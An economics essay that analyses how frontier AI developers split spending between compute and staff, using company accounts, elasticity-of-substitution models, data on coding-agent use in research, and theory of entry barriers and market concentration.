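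The recent company ratios are higher, but much of the gap arises because they count different costs. Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of running models for customers and the cost of sales and administrative staff. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's R&D compute cost at least $5.9 billion, or 1.9 times the cost of its entire staff, which is within the 2024 range. Dividing by the cost of research staff alone would give a higher ratio, but the prospectus figures above do not show how much higher. The comparison is only weak evidence that the ratio has risen since the early models.

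Anthropic's accounts are better evidence, and they show no steady rise. The ratio fell from 4.3 to 2.8 between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, then doubled to 5.8 in the next quarter. To see why, it helps to write the ratio as

compute cost ÷ staff cost = (compute cost per employee) ÷ (staff cost per employee)

If pay per employee grows faster than compute per employee, the ratio falls, even though each person has more compute to work with.

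Anthropic's ratio of compute to staff spending fell in the year to mid-2026 because staff cost per employee grew faster than compute per employee. Its revenue per employee for the twelve months to September 2025 was $1.4 million, according to EconoTimes, which implies a workforce of roughly 1,900 at that date. A year later the workforce was 5,300. If these September headcounts are used for the preceding half-years, compute per employee rose about 40%, from about $1.2 million to $1.7 million per half-year, while staff cost per employee more than doubled, from about $280,000 to $595,000. Different headcounts would change these amounts but not the fall in the ratio, because headcount cancels out when compute per employee is divided by staff cost per employee.

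Anthropic reported that share-based pay rose by $1.9 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while cash pay rose by only $510 million. Excluding share-based pay, the compute-to-staff ratio would have been at least 7 in the first half of 2026. It would also have risen over the year, unless shares already made up more than about half of staff costs in the first half of 2025. So the fall in the measured ratio probably reflects Anthropic's rising valuation more than any change in how it divides its cash between compute and staff.

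The jump in the third quarter of 2026 was also partly due to price, because Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute. Anthropic did not say how large a premium it paid over long-term prices. If the premium was 50%, the ratio would have been 4.8 at long-term prices instead of 5.8. If it was 100%, the ratio would have been 4.3. Both figures are well above the 2.8 of the previous half-year, so Anthropic was probably also using more compute relative to its staff.

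A fall in staff costs relative to revenue does not necessarily mean that a developer is shifting its spending towards compute. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 and 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026. Compute costs also fell, from 172% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to 57% a year later. Both fell as a share of revenue because sales grew quickly.

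### Compute per head

Compute per employee, by contrast, has clearly risen. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its compute spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's headcount rose from 85 to 300 during 2023, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it rose from about 940 to 5,300, or 2.7 times a year.

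| Anthropic | Compute at a yearly rate | Employees at end of period | Compute per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43 billion | 300 | $1.4 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $8.2 billion | About 1,900 | $4.3 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $39.5 billion | 5,300 | $7.4 million |

The first row understates compute per head, because Anthropic had far fewer than 300 employees for most of 2023. Dividing by the average of its headcounts at the start and end of the year would give about $2.2 million. Even so, compute per head more than tripled in under three years. Some of the latest increase comes from the expensive short-term rentals.

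OpenAI seems to be on a similar path, although its headcount is uncertain. Pasricha reports that it had 770 employees in late 2023, up from 375 that February. Epoch AI's staff data from autumn 2025 implied growth of about 1.7 times a year. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to the introduction to Epoch AI's data on chip users, compared with the $17.2 billion it paid Microsoft in 2025. If compute spending triples each year while staff grows 1.7 times, compute spending per employee rises by about three-quarters annually.

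The two companies look closer together when compute is measured in chips. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Estimates of OpenAI's staff in autumn 2025 range from about 3,000, based on media reports, to 7,400, from market research firms, which gives between 230 and 570 H100-equivalents per employee. The earlier figure of about 225 for Anthropic used its September 2026 headcount. Steady growth between September 2025 and September 2026 would put its headcount at roughly 2,500 at the end of 2025, which gives 480. The staff numbers are too uncertain to show which company had more computing power per person.

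The same problem affects Google DeepMind even more. Epoch AI estimates that it had between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. The range is wide because nobody outside Google knows how the company divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products. If an outside estimate of 6,700 employees is right, Google DeepMind had about 150 to 370 H100-equivalents per employee.

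### Comparison with other industries

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes employee pay and gross operating surplus for each industry. Dividing surplus by pay gives a ratio of capital income to labour income. Surplus includes profit, so it can vary widely with prices, especially in oil. The ratios below are therefore approximate ranges for the early 2020s. They can be used to rank industries but not for finer comparisons.

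| Industry in the US accounts | Surplus divided by pay |
|---|---|
| Petroleum and coal products, mainly oil refining | 5 or more in most years |
| Utilities, mainly electricity | About 2.5 to 3 |
| Chemicals, including drugs | About 2 to 3 |
| Computer and electronic products, including chips | Below 1 |
| Legal services | Below 1 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the capital share in the US private nonfarm business sector at about two-fifths, which means roughly 65 cents going to capital for each dollar going to labor.

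Two of the categories are broader than the industries of interest. Chip factories are among the most expensive buildings in the world, but the electronics category also includes companies that design chips, assemble instruments and write software for them, all of which employ many engineers. Drug companies probably have a higher ratio than other chemical companies, because patents let them charge far more than their costs and the accounts record the profit as surplus. In legal services, the accounts overstate the role of capital because law firm partners take their earnings as a share of the profits, even though much of that is payment for their work.

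National accounts treat rented chips as their owner's capital, so a developer's cloud bill counts as a purchase, like a refinery's crude oil, and not as part of the developer's surplus. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its ratio of surplus to staff costs would be slightly negative before any adjustment for R&D, and lower than a law firm's. Its compute-to-staff ratios of 2.8 for that half and 5.8 for the following quarter therefore can't be compared with the surplus ratios of electricity companies and oil refineries, although the figures are similar.

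One way to make the comparison fairer is to add the value of Anthropic's research to its output, as national accounts would. Using the earlier rough estimate of $7.5 billion for the half-year's research, Anthropic's surplus would be about $6.8 billion and its ratio 2.2. Another way is to keep treating the rent as a capital cost but subtract the part that pays for electricity, maintenance and the supplier's staff. If that part is a fifth of the rent, the ratio is 2.3 for the first half of 2026 and 4.6 for the third quarter.

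Both methods place Anthropic near electricity and chemicals for the first half of the year, well above electronics and law but below oil refining. On the second method, Anthropic's third-quarter ratio is close to that of refining, but compute was unusually expensive that quarter. MiniMax and Z.ai, at 3.0 and 2.1 after the same deduction of a fifth, are in the same part of the ranking. Frontier AI is therefore capital-intensive compared with the economy as a whole, but it is not an extreme case.

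Anthropic's compute spending is extreme when measured per employee. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending $7.4 million a year on compute for each employee. If an electricity company's employees cost $150,000 a year each, a ratio of capital income to staff costs of 3 means $450,000 of capital income per employee, about one-sixteenth of Anthropic's figure. The cost ratios are close only because Anthropic's employees cost nearly $1.3 million a year each.

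## Why do developers spend more on compute than on staff, and will AI researchers change that?

Frontier developers spend several dollars on compute for each dollar on staff because adding compute improves models fairly predictably, and because they can buy chips faster than they can hire experienced researchers. How the split changes as chips get cheaper depends on how easily compute can replace people's effort. For example, a researcher with plenty of compute can train a small model with fifty different settings and keep the best, while one with little compute has to think harder and try only two or three. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%.

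### A formula for the ratio

The usual starting point is a production function in which σ is the same whatever the mix of inputs. If K is the amount of compute, L the amount of labour and F the research they produce, then

F = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute contributes. When σ is 1, the function becomes K^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

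A developer that minimises its costs moves money between compute and staff until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. With w as the wage and r as the price of a unit of compute, this means

(a/(1 − a)) × (L/K)^(1/σ) = r/w

Solving for K/L gives the amount of compute per person, (a/(1 − a))^σ × (w/r)^σ. Multiplying that by r/w turns quantities into spending:

rK/(wL) = (a/(1 − a))^σ × (w/r)^(σ−1)

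The left side is the compute-to-staff ratio. Suppose it starts at 3, and compute then becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages.

| σ | Compute per person | Compute-to-staff ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rises 3.2 times | Falls from 3 to 0.95 |
| 1 | Rises 10 times | Stays at 3 |
| 2.58 | Rises 380 times | Rises from 3 to 114 |

When σ is 0.5, compute and labour are complements. If the price of compute then falls by 90%, the developer buys about three times as much compute per person, so compute takes up less of the budget. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and the developer buys so much more compute that total spending on it rises. One shaky estimate puts σ at 2.58, which would eventually leave staff with less than 1% of the budget.

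### The weight on compute

When σ is 1, prices drop out of the formula and the ratio is a/(1 − a). A ratio of 3 would mean a weight on compute of 0.75. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson mainly assumed a σ of 1 when they measured how much compute contributes to AI research in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). They collected data on 151 models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer-vision tasks, and estimated each team's skill from its members' publications.

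One study found that a firm doing research with deep learning, the technique behind current AI models, would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering. In 2020, universities spent about 6% of their research budgets in those fields on equipment and software. Five times that share is 30%, or 43 cents of capital for each dollar of other spending, which is far below the ratio at frontier developers today. The study ended before ChatGPT was released, and most of the published vision models it covered were very small by today's standards.

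Besiroglu and colleagues also explain why a higher weight on capital matters over time. In their model, the long-run growth rate of ideas is

n × (β + γ)/(1 − β − θ)

where n is population growth, and β, γ and θ are the percentage increases in research output from 1% more capital, scientists and existing ideas. They set γ at 0.4 and θ at 0.5. With β at 0.05, capital receives 11% of research spending and ideas grow at the rate n. With β at 0.2, capital receives 33% and ideas grow twice as fast. The reason is that extra income can pay for more machines, which make scientists more productive and raise income again, while the number of scientists grows only with the population. A single company faces a milder version of the same limit, because it can hire researchers from its rivals but the industry as a whole has to train them.

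A σ of 1 means chip prices can't affect the ratio, so this approach can't show whether developers have been replacing labor with cheap compute.

### Substitution or dearer experiments

A rising ratio can have a cause other than developers substituting compute for staff. Methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one, so researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of the model they plan to build. As leading models grow, each such experiment takes more compute. The relevant input to research is therefore the number of experiments, and each one can become more expensive even as the price of compute falls.

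If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a developer's compute-to-staff ratio could rise 3.2 times for either of two reasons. The developer could be replacing researchers' effort with compute, with a σ of 1.5. Alternatively, experiments and researchers could be complements, with a σ of 0.5, while frontier experiments have come to need 100 times as much compute, making each one ten times more expensive relative to wages. Compute per researcher rises 32 times in both cases, so these figures can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

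If compute and research effort are substitutes, a developer that suddenly gains many more researchers, human or artificial, but no more chips can still achieve a lot, because the new researchers can choose experiments more carefully. But if experiments are a strong complement to research effort, most of the new researchers will be waiting for compute.

### Evidence from four developers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which description fits. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2016 for OpenAI, 2014 for Google DeepMind, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They report 27 yearly observations, although these periods add up to 25.

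Taking logarithms of the formula for compute per person gives a straight line,

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

so σ is the slope when one plots compute per employee against the price of labour relative to compute. The constant differs from one company to another. The second version of the model replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the year's models, multiplied by a constant for how far researchers can scale an experiment down. In practice this adds training compute to the regression as another explanatory variable.

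The estimate of σ was 2.58 with compute as the input (standard error 0.34, or 0.66 when calculated by simulation) and −0.10 with frontier experiments as the input (standard error 0.18, or 0.42 by simulation). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

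The conflict comes from whether compute is measured in raw units or in experiments. Over the decade, a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and staff's share of spending fell. On this measure, developers were spending more on the input that had become cheaper, as they would if compute and staff were substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that the cost of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages, so when compute is measured in experiments, spending shifted toward the input that had become more expensive, as it would if the two were complements.

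Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

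They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That is accurate for the experiments column but overstated for the other, where the elasticity of 0.89 is below 1 and so implies that compute and staff are complements. If compute became ten times cheaper, the ratio would fall by about a fifth with an elasticity of 0.89 but rise 38-fold with one of 2.58. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out complements either.

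The data behind both columns are thin. The headcounts include everyone from researchers to sales staff. The pay figures for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years come from financial statements, but many of the others come from job advertisements and salary websites. Research compute is the weakest variable. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI, also relying on press reports, found that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, more than training and inference together.

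Using the wrong fraction would only shift the constant if the true fraction never changed, but if it did change, both estimates could be wrong. The problem is worse for the experiments version, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, because a fixed fraction means that the number of frontier experiments also never changes. The fixed fraction also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why that version appears to account for 98% of the variation.

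Better data from the same companies would still leave some problems. Wages, computing power and model size all moved in the same direction for a decade, so their effects are hard to separate. Standard errors based on four companies tend to be too small. The method also assumes that developers could buy as much compute and hire as many researchers as they wanted at the going price, which was often untrue during chip shortages.

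Anthropic's staff cost per employee roughly doubled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, while its compute-to-staff ratio fell by about a third. If compute prices had been constant, this would imply a σ of about 0.4. But much of the increase in staff cost came from the rising value of its shares, and there is no reason to think managers responded to that as they would to higher salaries. The evidence so far is compatible with compute and staff being anything from very strong complements to strong substitutes.

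### When compute does the researchers' work

Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did no research work before 2025. For later years, their model allows labour to come from two sources:

L = H + (A × K_inf)/c

Here H is human labour, K_inf is the compute used to run AI models, A is the quality of the algorithms, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the starting level of quality. The second term is the number of AI researchers the developer can run. This assumes each is a perfect substitute for a human researcher, which current models are not. Still, compute now appears in the production function twice, as equipment for experiments and as part of the workforce.

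OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, shows how quickly the second use has grown. Before June 2026, coding agents (AI models that write and run programs with some independence) ran for less total time in OpenAI's research organisation than its staff worked. By mid-August, the organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday.

Inference use varies widely among OpenAI's researchers. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

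Use kept rising in the autumn. Median use in October was $2,400 a day, and running time averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers an update that OpenAI published on 18 November. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day. The median doubled twice in about two months from August, which fits the trend that Emberson, writing for Epoch AI, found in OpenAI's data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

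Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, about half of what Anthropic was spending per employee in the third quarter of 2026. The cost to OpenAI is lower, because customer prices include a profit margin. But the average researcher's use is probably well above the median, because a minority use so much.

Running time is a poor measure of how much work agents complete, because it is higher for slower agents and includes time spent on failed attempts. OpenAI therefore also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

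According to the update reported by The Rundown AI, the success rate without any intervention rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so better models may account for only part of the increase.

### Capital in the accounts, labour in the work

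A company's accounts record compute the same way whether the compute trains a model, answers a customer or runs an agent that fixes a researcher's code. In all three cases the company is paying to use chips, which are capital. In the third case, though, the agent does work that the company would otherwise have paid an employee to do, or left undone.

*Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) asks whether such "digital labor" should count as a separate factor of production. It argues that AI can be a near-perfect substitute for people in structured, rule-based tasks, but is more likely to work alongside them where tasks require judgement. A separate factor is hard to measure, though, because the same chips can switch from running an experiment to running a team of agents within a day. OpenAI, for example, shifted computing power between models in August, when new security rules restricted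 work on its Astra model. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

A simpler solution is to divide compute by what it does. Let A now stand for the yearly cost of compute that runs agents for the developer's own staff, T for the cost of all other compute, and S for staff costs. The usual ratio is then

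(T + A)/S

and a ratio of equipment to work, whoever or whatever does the work, is

T/(S + A)

The two can move in opposite directions. In the hypothetical developer below, all amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Other compute (T) | Agent compute (A) | Staff (S) | Usual ratio | Equipment-to-work ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few agents | 280 | 20 | 100 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Ten times as many agents | 280 | 200 | 100 | 4.8 | 0.9 |
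| The same agents, half the staff | 280 | 200 | 50 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The developer in the second row looks more capital-intensive by the usual measure, even though it has no more equipment for training and experiments than before and much more labour using that equipment.

A rough calculation shows that the distinction already matters for Anthropic. By April 2026, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, had overtaken its cash pay. If the two were only equal in the third quarter, at about $0.6 billion each, and running the models cost 60% of the customer price, as Anthropic's 2025 gross margin suggests, then agent compute cost $0.36 billion. Anthropic's ratio for the quarter would be 4.6 on the new definition instead of 5.8. If internal use had reached four times cash pay, the ratio would be 2.7.

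The equipment-to-work ratio should value agents at what they cost to run, because valuing an agent-workday at a human's daily pay would assume that the two are equally productive. Some compute is also hard to classify as equipment or work. An agent that writes practice problems for the next model is doing a job people used to do, but its output goes straight into training. Developers would have to publish how they divide their compute between the two categories and the rule they used, and none of them does so in its accounts.

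### Whether human work remains the bottleneck

Developers may keep spending a substantial share of their budgets on staff even as agents take over research work, because research consists of many tasks and progress depends on all of them. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, and agents learn to do eight days' worth of it instantly. The project still takes two days, so the researcher can finish at most five times as many projects, however cheap the agents become.

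OpenAI's data provide some evidence for this view. High-level planning made up very little of what its agents wrote. OpenAI expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the main bottlenecks. In the interviews described by The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". Udinmwen reports that agents did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference.

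The reply is that the bottleneck is shrinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models this by dividing research into a range of tasks, of which AI can perform a share α. Capability improvements raise α, while efficiency improvements let the same chips do more work on the tasks already automated. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61, a value taken from the economic model GATE. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, total research would be (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human staff could produce alone.

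Tadepalli keeps staff and chips fixed. If a developer can choose both, the same cost-minimising step as before gives

agent compute cost ÷ staff cost = (α/(1 − α)) × (w/p)^(σ−1)

where p is the cost of having AI do one unit of a researcher's work. The table applies both formulas, and assumes for the last column that AI does this work at a tenth of the human cost.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum gain in research, σ = 0 | Maximum gain, σ = 0.61 | Agent compute per dollar of staff cost, σ = 0.61 |
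|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times | $0.41 |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times | $1.63 |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times | $3.67 |

The ten-day project corresponds to 80% in the column where σ is zero. Allowing even modest substitution between tasks raises the ceiling from 5 to 62. The last column excludes compute for training models, running experiments and serving customers.

Cheaper agents alone would lower the figures in the last column, because σ is below 1 and the remaining human tasks would take a growing share of the cost. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and use it to explain why live concerts and haircuts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. In this model, agents raise the compute-to-staff ratio mainly by learning to do new tasks, and only if the share of tasks they can do grows fast enough to outweigh the effect of their falling price.

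Tadepalli estimates that this share is rising very fast, using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time a human needs to do it, for an AI model to complete it with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the mix of long and short tasks in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. At that rate, human-only work would shrink by about 90% a year.

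OpenAI's experience suggests a slower pace. Between March and October 2026, the proportion of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents failed to complete unaided fell from 87% to 65%, a drop of a quarter in seven months. At Tadepalli's rate, more than three-quarters of human-only work would disappear in that time. The measures differ, and researchers may have delegated harder tasks as the agents improved, which would make the agents' progress look smaller than it was. But real research tasks are messier than METR's tests, which is a reason to doubt the faster rate.

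Tadepalli's main result concerns whether AI research could keep accelerating without more chips or people. For that to happen, each doubling of research effort must at least double both efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the ceiling. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration. Efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, which means a developer would more often run short of AI labour than of tasks for it to do.

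AI may take over even the tasks that seem safest from automation. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff sampled ideas from the development of GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that the coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind these figures.

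Overall progress has sped up much less than the use of agents has grown. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. That is a large effect, but much smaller than the elevenfold increase in agents' running time at OpenAI. Bottlenecks in human work or a shortage of compute for experiments could explain the gap.

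In Tadepalli's model, compute only runs automated researchers, so the model leaves out that second possibility. If the experiments version of Whitfill and Wu's model is right, a developer with a million AI researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, and the researchers themselves would be using chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI also expects compute to become a more important constraint as other constraints ease.

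How developers divide their research compute between agents and experiments could eventually show which model is right. Suppose AI does most research work, so the cost of running agents effectively sets the wage. Suppose also that agents become ten times cheaper while experiments cost the same. The ratio of spending on experiments to spending on all research labour, human and artificial, would then rise by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 0.5, but fall by 97% if σ is 2.58.

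## Do capital-intensive industries end up with fewer firms?

Capital-intensive industries do have fewer firms on average, but the link is weak. Farming and bulk shipping use a lot of capital per worker, yet have thousands of firms. Just four accounting firms, which spend most of their money on people, audit nearly all of Britain's largest listed companies.

The usual argument is that capital-intensive production needs a large outlay, that a large outlay deters new firms from entering, and that an industry few firms enter ends up with few firms. Economists have mostly debated whether large outlays deter entry, but the other two steps can also fail.

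### Bain and Stigler on barriers to entry

In *Barriers to new competition*, Bain (1956) studied 20 American manufacturing industries to find conditions that let established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new rivals. He called these conditions barriers to entry, and two of them involve capital.

Minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a firm reaches the lowest attainable unit cost, can limit the number of firms in an industry. Suppose an efficient plant would add 20% to an industry's output. If customers spend the same total whatever the price, the extra output cuts the price by about 17%. An entrant would then lose money even if, before it entered, the price had been 15% above its unit cost. A plant that added 0.2% would hardly affect the price.

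Bain's estimates of efficient scale varied widely. An efficient typewriter plant needed 10% to 30% of the industry's capacity and a tractor plant 10% to 15%, but a flour mill needed only 0.1% to 0.5%. The country therefore had room for three to ten efficient typewriter plants and 200 to 1,000 flour mills. In most of the industries, an efficient plant needed less than about 2.5% of national capacity, though where markets were regional it needed a larger share of its own market.

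The other barrier is the amount of money needed. A new firm may be unable to borrow enough to build a steelworks, or may have to pay more interest than an established company with a record of repaying its debts.

George Stigler objected in 1968 that established firms had to pay for their plants too. He defined a barrier to entry as a cost that new firms must bear and existing firms do not. By that definition, a $1 billion plant is not a barrier if every firm pays $1 billion for it, but higher borrowing costs for new firms are. If an established firm borrows the $1 billion at 6% and a newcomer borrows it at 10%, the newcomer pays $40 million more a year in interest.

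American courts have used both definitions. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) describes a 1984 case against the telephone company AT&T in which the court called large capital requirements an important barrier to entry. Two years later, another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers to entry in insurance. McAfee and Mialon propose separate terms for the two ideas, because a cost that every firm pays can still delay entry, and customers pay higher prices until new firms enter.

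*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a small model to show that Stigler's comparison between old and new firms is the wrong one for predicting the number of firms. A monopolist faces the demand curve Q = 1 − P, where Q is quantity sold and P is price, and production costs nothing. Each new firm must pay an entry cost F that it cannot recover. After entry, the firms compete as in Cournot's model, each choosing its output given what the others produce. N new firms can cover their costs if F is less than 1/(N + 2)².

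With F at 0.05, two firms enter and the price falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With F at 0.12, nobody enters and the price stays at 0.50. The amount the monopolist paid earlier affects neither result, because that money is already spent. So a cost that falls equally on every firm can limit the number of firms, as Bain thought, even though it is not a barrier in Stigler's sense.

### Costs that a firm can recover

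In their 1982 theory of contestable markets, William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that even very large outlays protect established firms only if the costs are sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover them if it leaves the market.

Suppose a single ferry company serves an island. It has fixed costs of $10 million a year, carries a million passengers, and spends another $5 on each, so its average cost is $15. If it charges $20, a rival can bring in a ship, charge $19, carry everyone for a year and make $4 million. When the first company cuts its fares, the rival sells the ship or moves it to another route. Knowing this, the first company has to keep its fare close to $15.

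A rival that had to build a terminal useless for anything else would hesitate, because the established company could cut its fares within days and the rival would lose the cost of the terminal. Steel plants are more like the terminal than the ship. A lecture on entry from MIT OpenCourseWare uses them as its example of a sunk cost, since nobody can turn a steel plant into anything else.

A perfectly contestable market may still have only one firm, as the ferry route does, because one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than two. The theory concerns what a lone firm can charge, and gives no reason to expect many firms in an industry with large economies of scale.

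Real markets are rarely so contestable. *Inter-Industry Studies of Structure and Performance* (Schmalensee, 1989) surveys several decades of research. One of its firmer findings is that prices within an industry are higher where fewer firms compete. Researchers found this even for air travel, although airlines can easily move aircraft between routes. The effect there was small, which fits the idea that sunk costs are the larger obstacle to entry.

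Sunk costs also make firms wait. A company that builds now loses the option of building later, when it will know more about demand. That option is worth more when the company could recover less of its spending. McAfee and Mialon point out that large sunk costs and uncertainty reinforce each other.

But an industry can still have many firms when sunk costs deter entry. Schmalensee's 2004 paper includes a second model in which every firm is tiny and discovers its running costs only after it has paid to enter. Suppose running costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20 per unit, and the fixed cost is $5. If a firm that leaves can recover the whole $5, entry continues until the price falls to $15. If it can recover half, the price falls only to about $19.60, and if it can recover nothing, to $20. Sunk costs have discouraged entry and raised the price, yet the market still consists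 of many small firms. If all of them merged and tried to charge more, new firms would enter and bring the price back down.

### How many firms a market has room for

The number of firms depends on how the cost of entry compares with the size of the market. A simple case is a market where customers spend a fixed total S, whatever the price. If firms together produce Q, the price is P = S/Q. Each unit costs c to produce, and firm i produces q_i, so its profit before the cost of entry is

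(S/Q − c) × q_i

Producing one more unit brings in the price S/Q but slightly lowers the price of everything the firm already sells, which costs it S × q_i/Q². A firm in Cournot competition stops expanding when

S/Q − S × q_i/Q² = c

With N identical firms, each produces Q/N, and the condition becomes P × (1 − 1/N) = c. This means that a fraction 1/N of the price is profit. Each firm's revenue is S/N, so

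profit per firm = S/N²

Firms enter until this profit only just covers the entry cost F, which gives

N = √(S/F)

S and F must cover the same period, such as a year's sales and a year's share of the entry cost. The formula only works with at least two firms, because a monopolist whose customers spend the same amount whatever the price would sell almost nothing at an enormous price. The table shows the formula's results for a market with sales of $10 billion a year.

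| | Entry cost of $100 million a year | Entry cost of $400 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 10 | 5 |
| Share of the four largest | 40% | 80% |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Price above unit cost | 11% | 25% |

Quadrupling the entry cost halves the number of firms. A large enough market can still support many firms at the higher cost. With sales of $100 billion, there would be room for 15 firms that each paid $400 million a year. The number of firms grows more slowly than the market because each additional firm pushes prices down for all of them.

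The square root comes from assuming Cournot competition, but profit per firm also falls as firms are added in most other models. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) shows this for a wide range of them. How fast it falls depends on how hard firms compete on price. If the firms in the table fixed prices so that a quarter of all revenue was profit, the market would have room for 25 firms at the lower entry cost and six at the higher. If they sold identical products and undercut each other until price equalled cost, a second firm could never recover its entry cost, so only one would enter.

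Tougher price competition should therefore leave fewer firms, even though people often treat a small number of firms as a sign of weak competition. Symeonidis found that more intense price competition did raise concentration in British manufacturing.

Having few firms is not always wasteful. In Schmalensee's first model, suppose the entry cost is just low enough for one firm to join the monopolist. The price falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and customers gain. But the newcomer spends 0.11 to enter a market that one firm could already supply, which is more than customers and firms together gain before subtracting that cost. Total welfare falls from about 0.38 to 0.33, not counting the monopolist's past spending.

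### When firms choose how much to spend

The formula treats the entry cost as fixed by technology, like the price of a flour mill. But in many industries firms decide how much to spend on advertising or research, and they spend more when the potential profits are larger. John Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost, and used it to explain why some industries stay concentrated however large their markets become.

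Suppose a firm can make a better product by spending more before it starts to sell. The lowest acceptable quality is 1 and costs F₀. A quality of u costs F₀ × u^β, where β measures how steeply the cost rises. If β is 4, doubling the quality multiplies the cost by 16. Customers buy whatever gives them the most quality per dollar, and firms then compete as before.

If all N firms have the same quality, one that improves its product by 1% raises its profit by 1% of 2S(N − 1)²/N³, and raises its outlay F by β%. It goes on improving the product until the gain equals the cost:

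β × F = 2S(N − 1)²/N³

Entry still continues until F = S/N². Substituting this into the equation above gives

N + 1/N = 2 + β/2

Market size, S, cancels out, so when β is 4 the number of firms is about 3.7 in any market large enough for firms to choose more than the lowest quality. The table compares this with the number of firms under a fixed entry cost of $100 million, with both left unrounded.

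| Yearly sales | Firms with a fixed entry cost | Firms when they choose quality | Outlay per firm when they choose quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3.2 | 3.2 | $100 million |
| $10 billion | 10 | 3.7 | $720 million |
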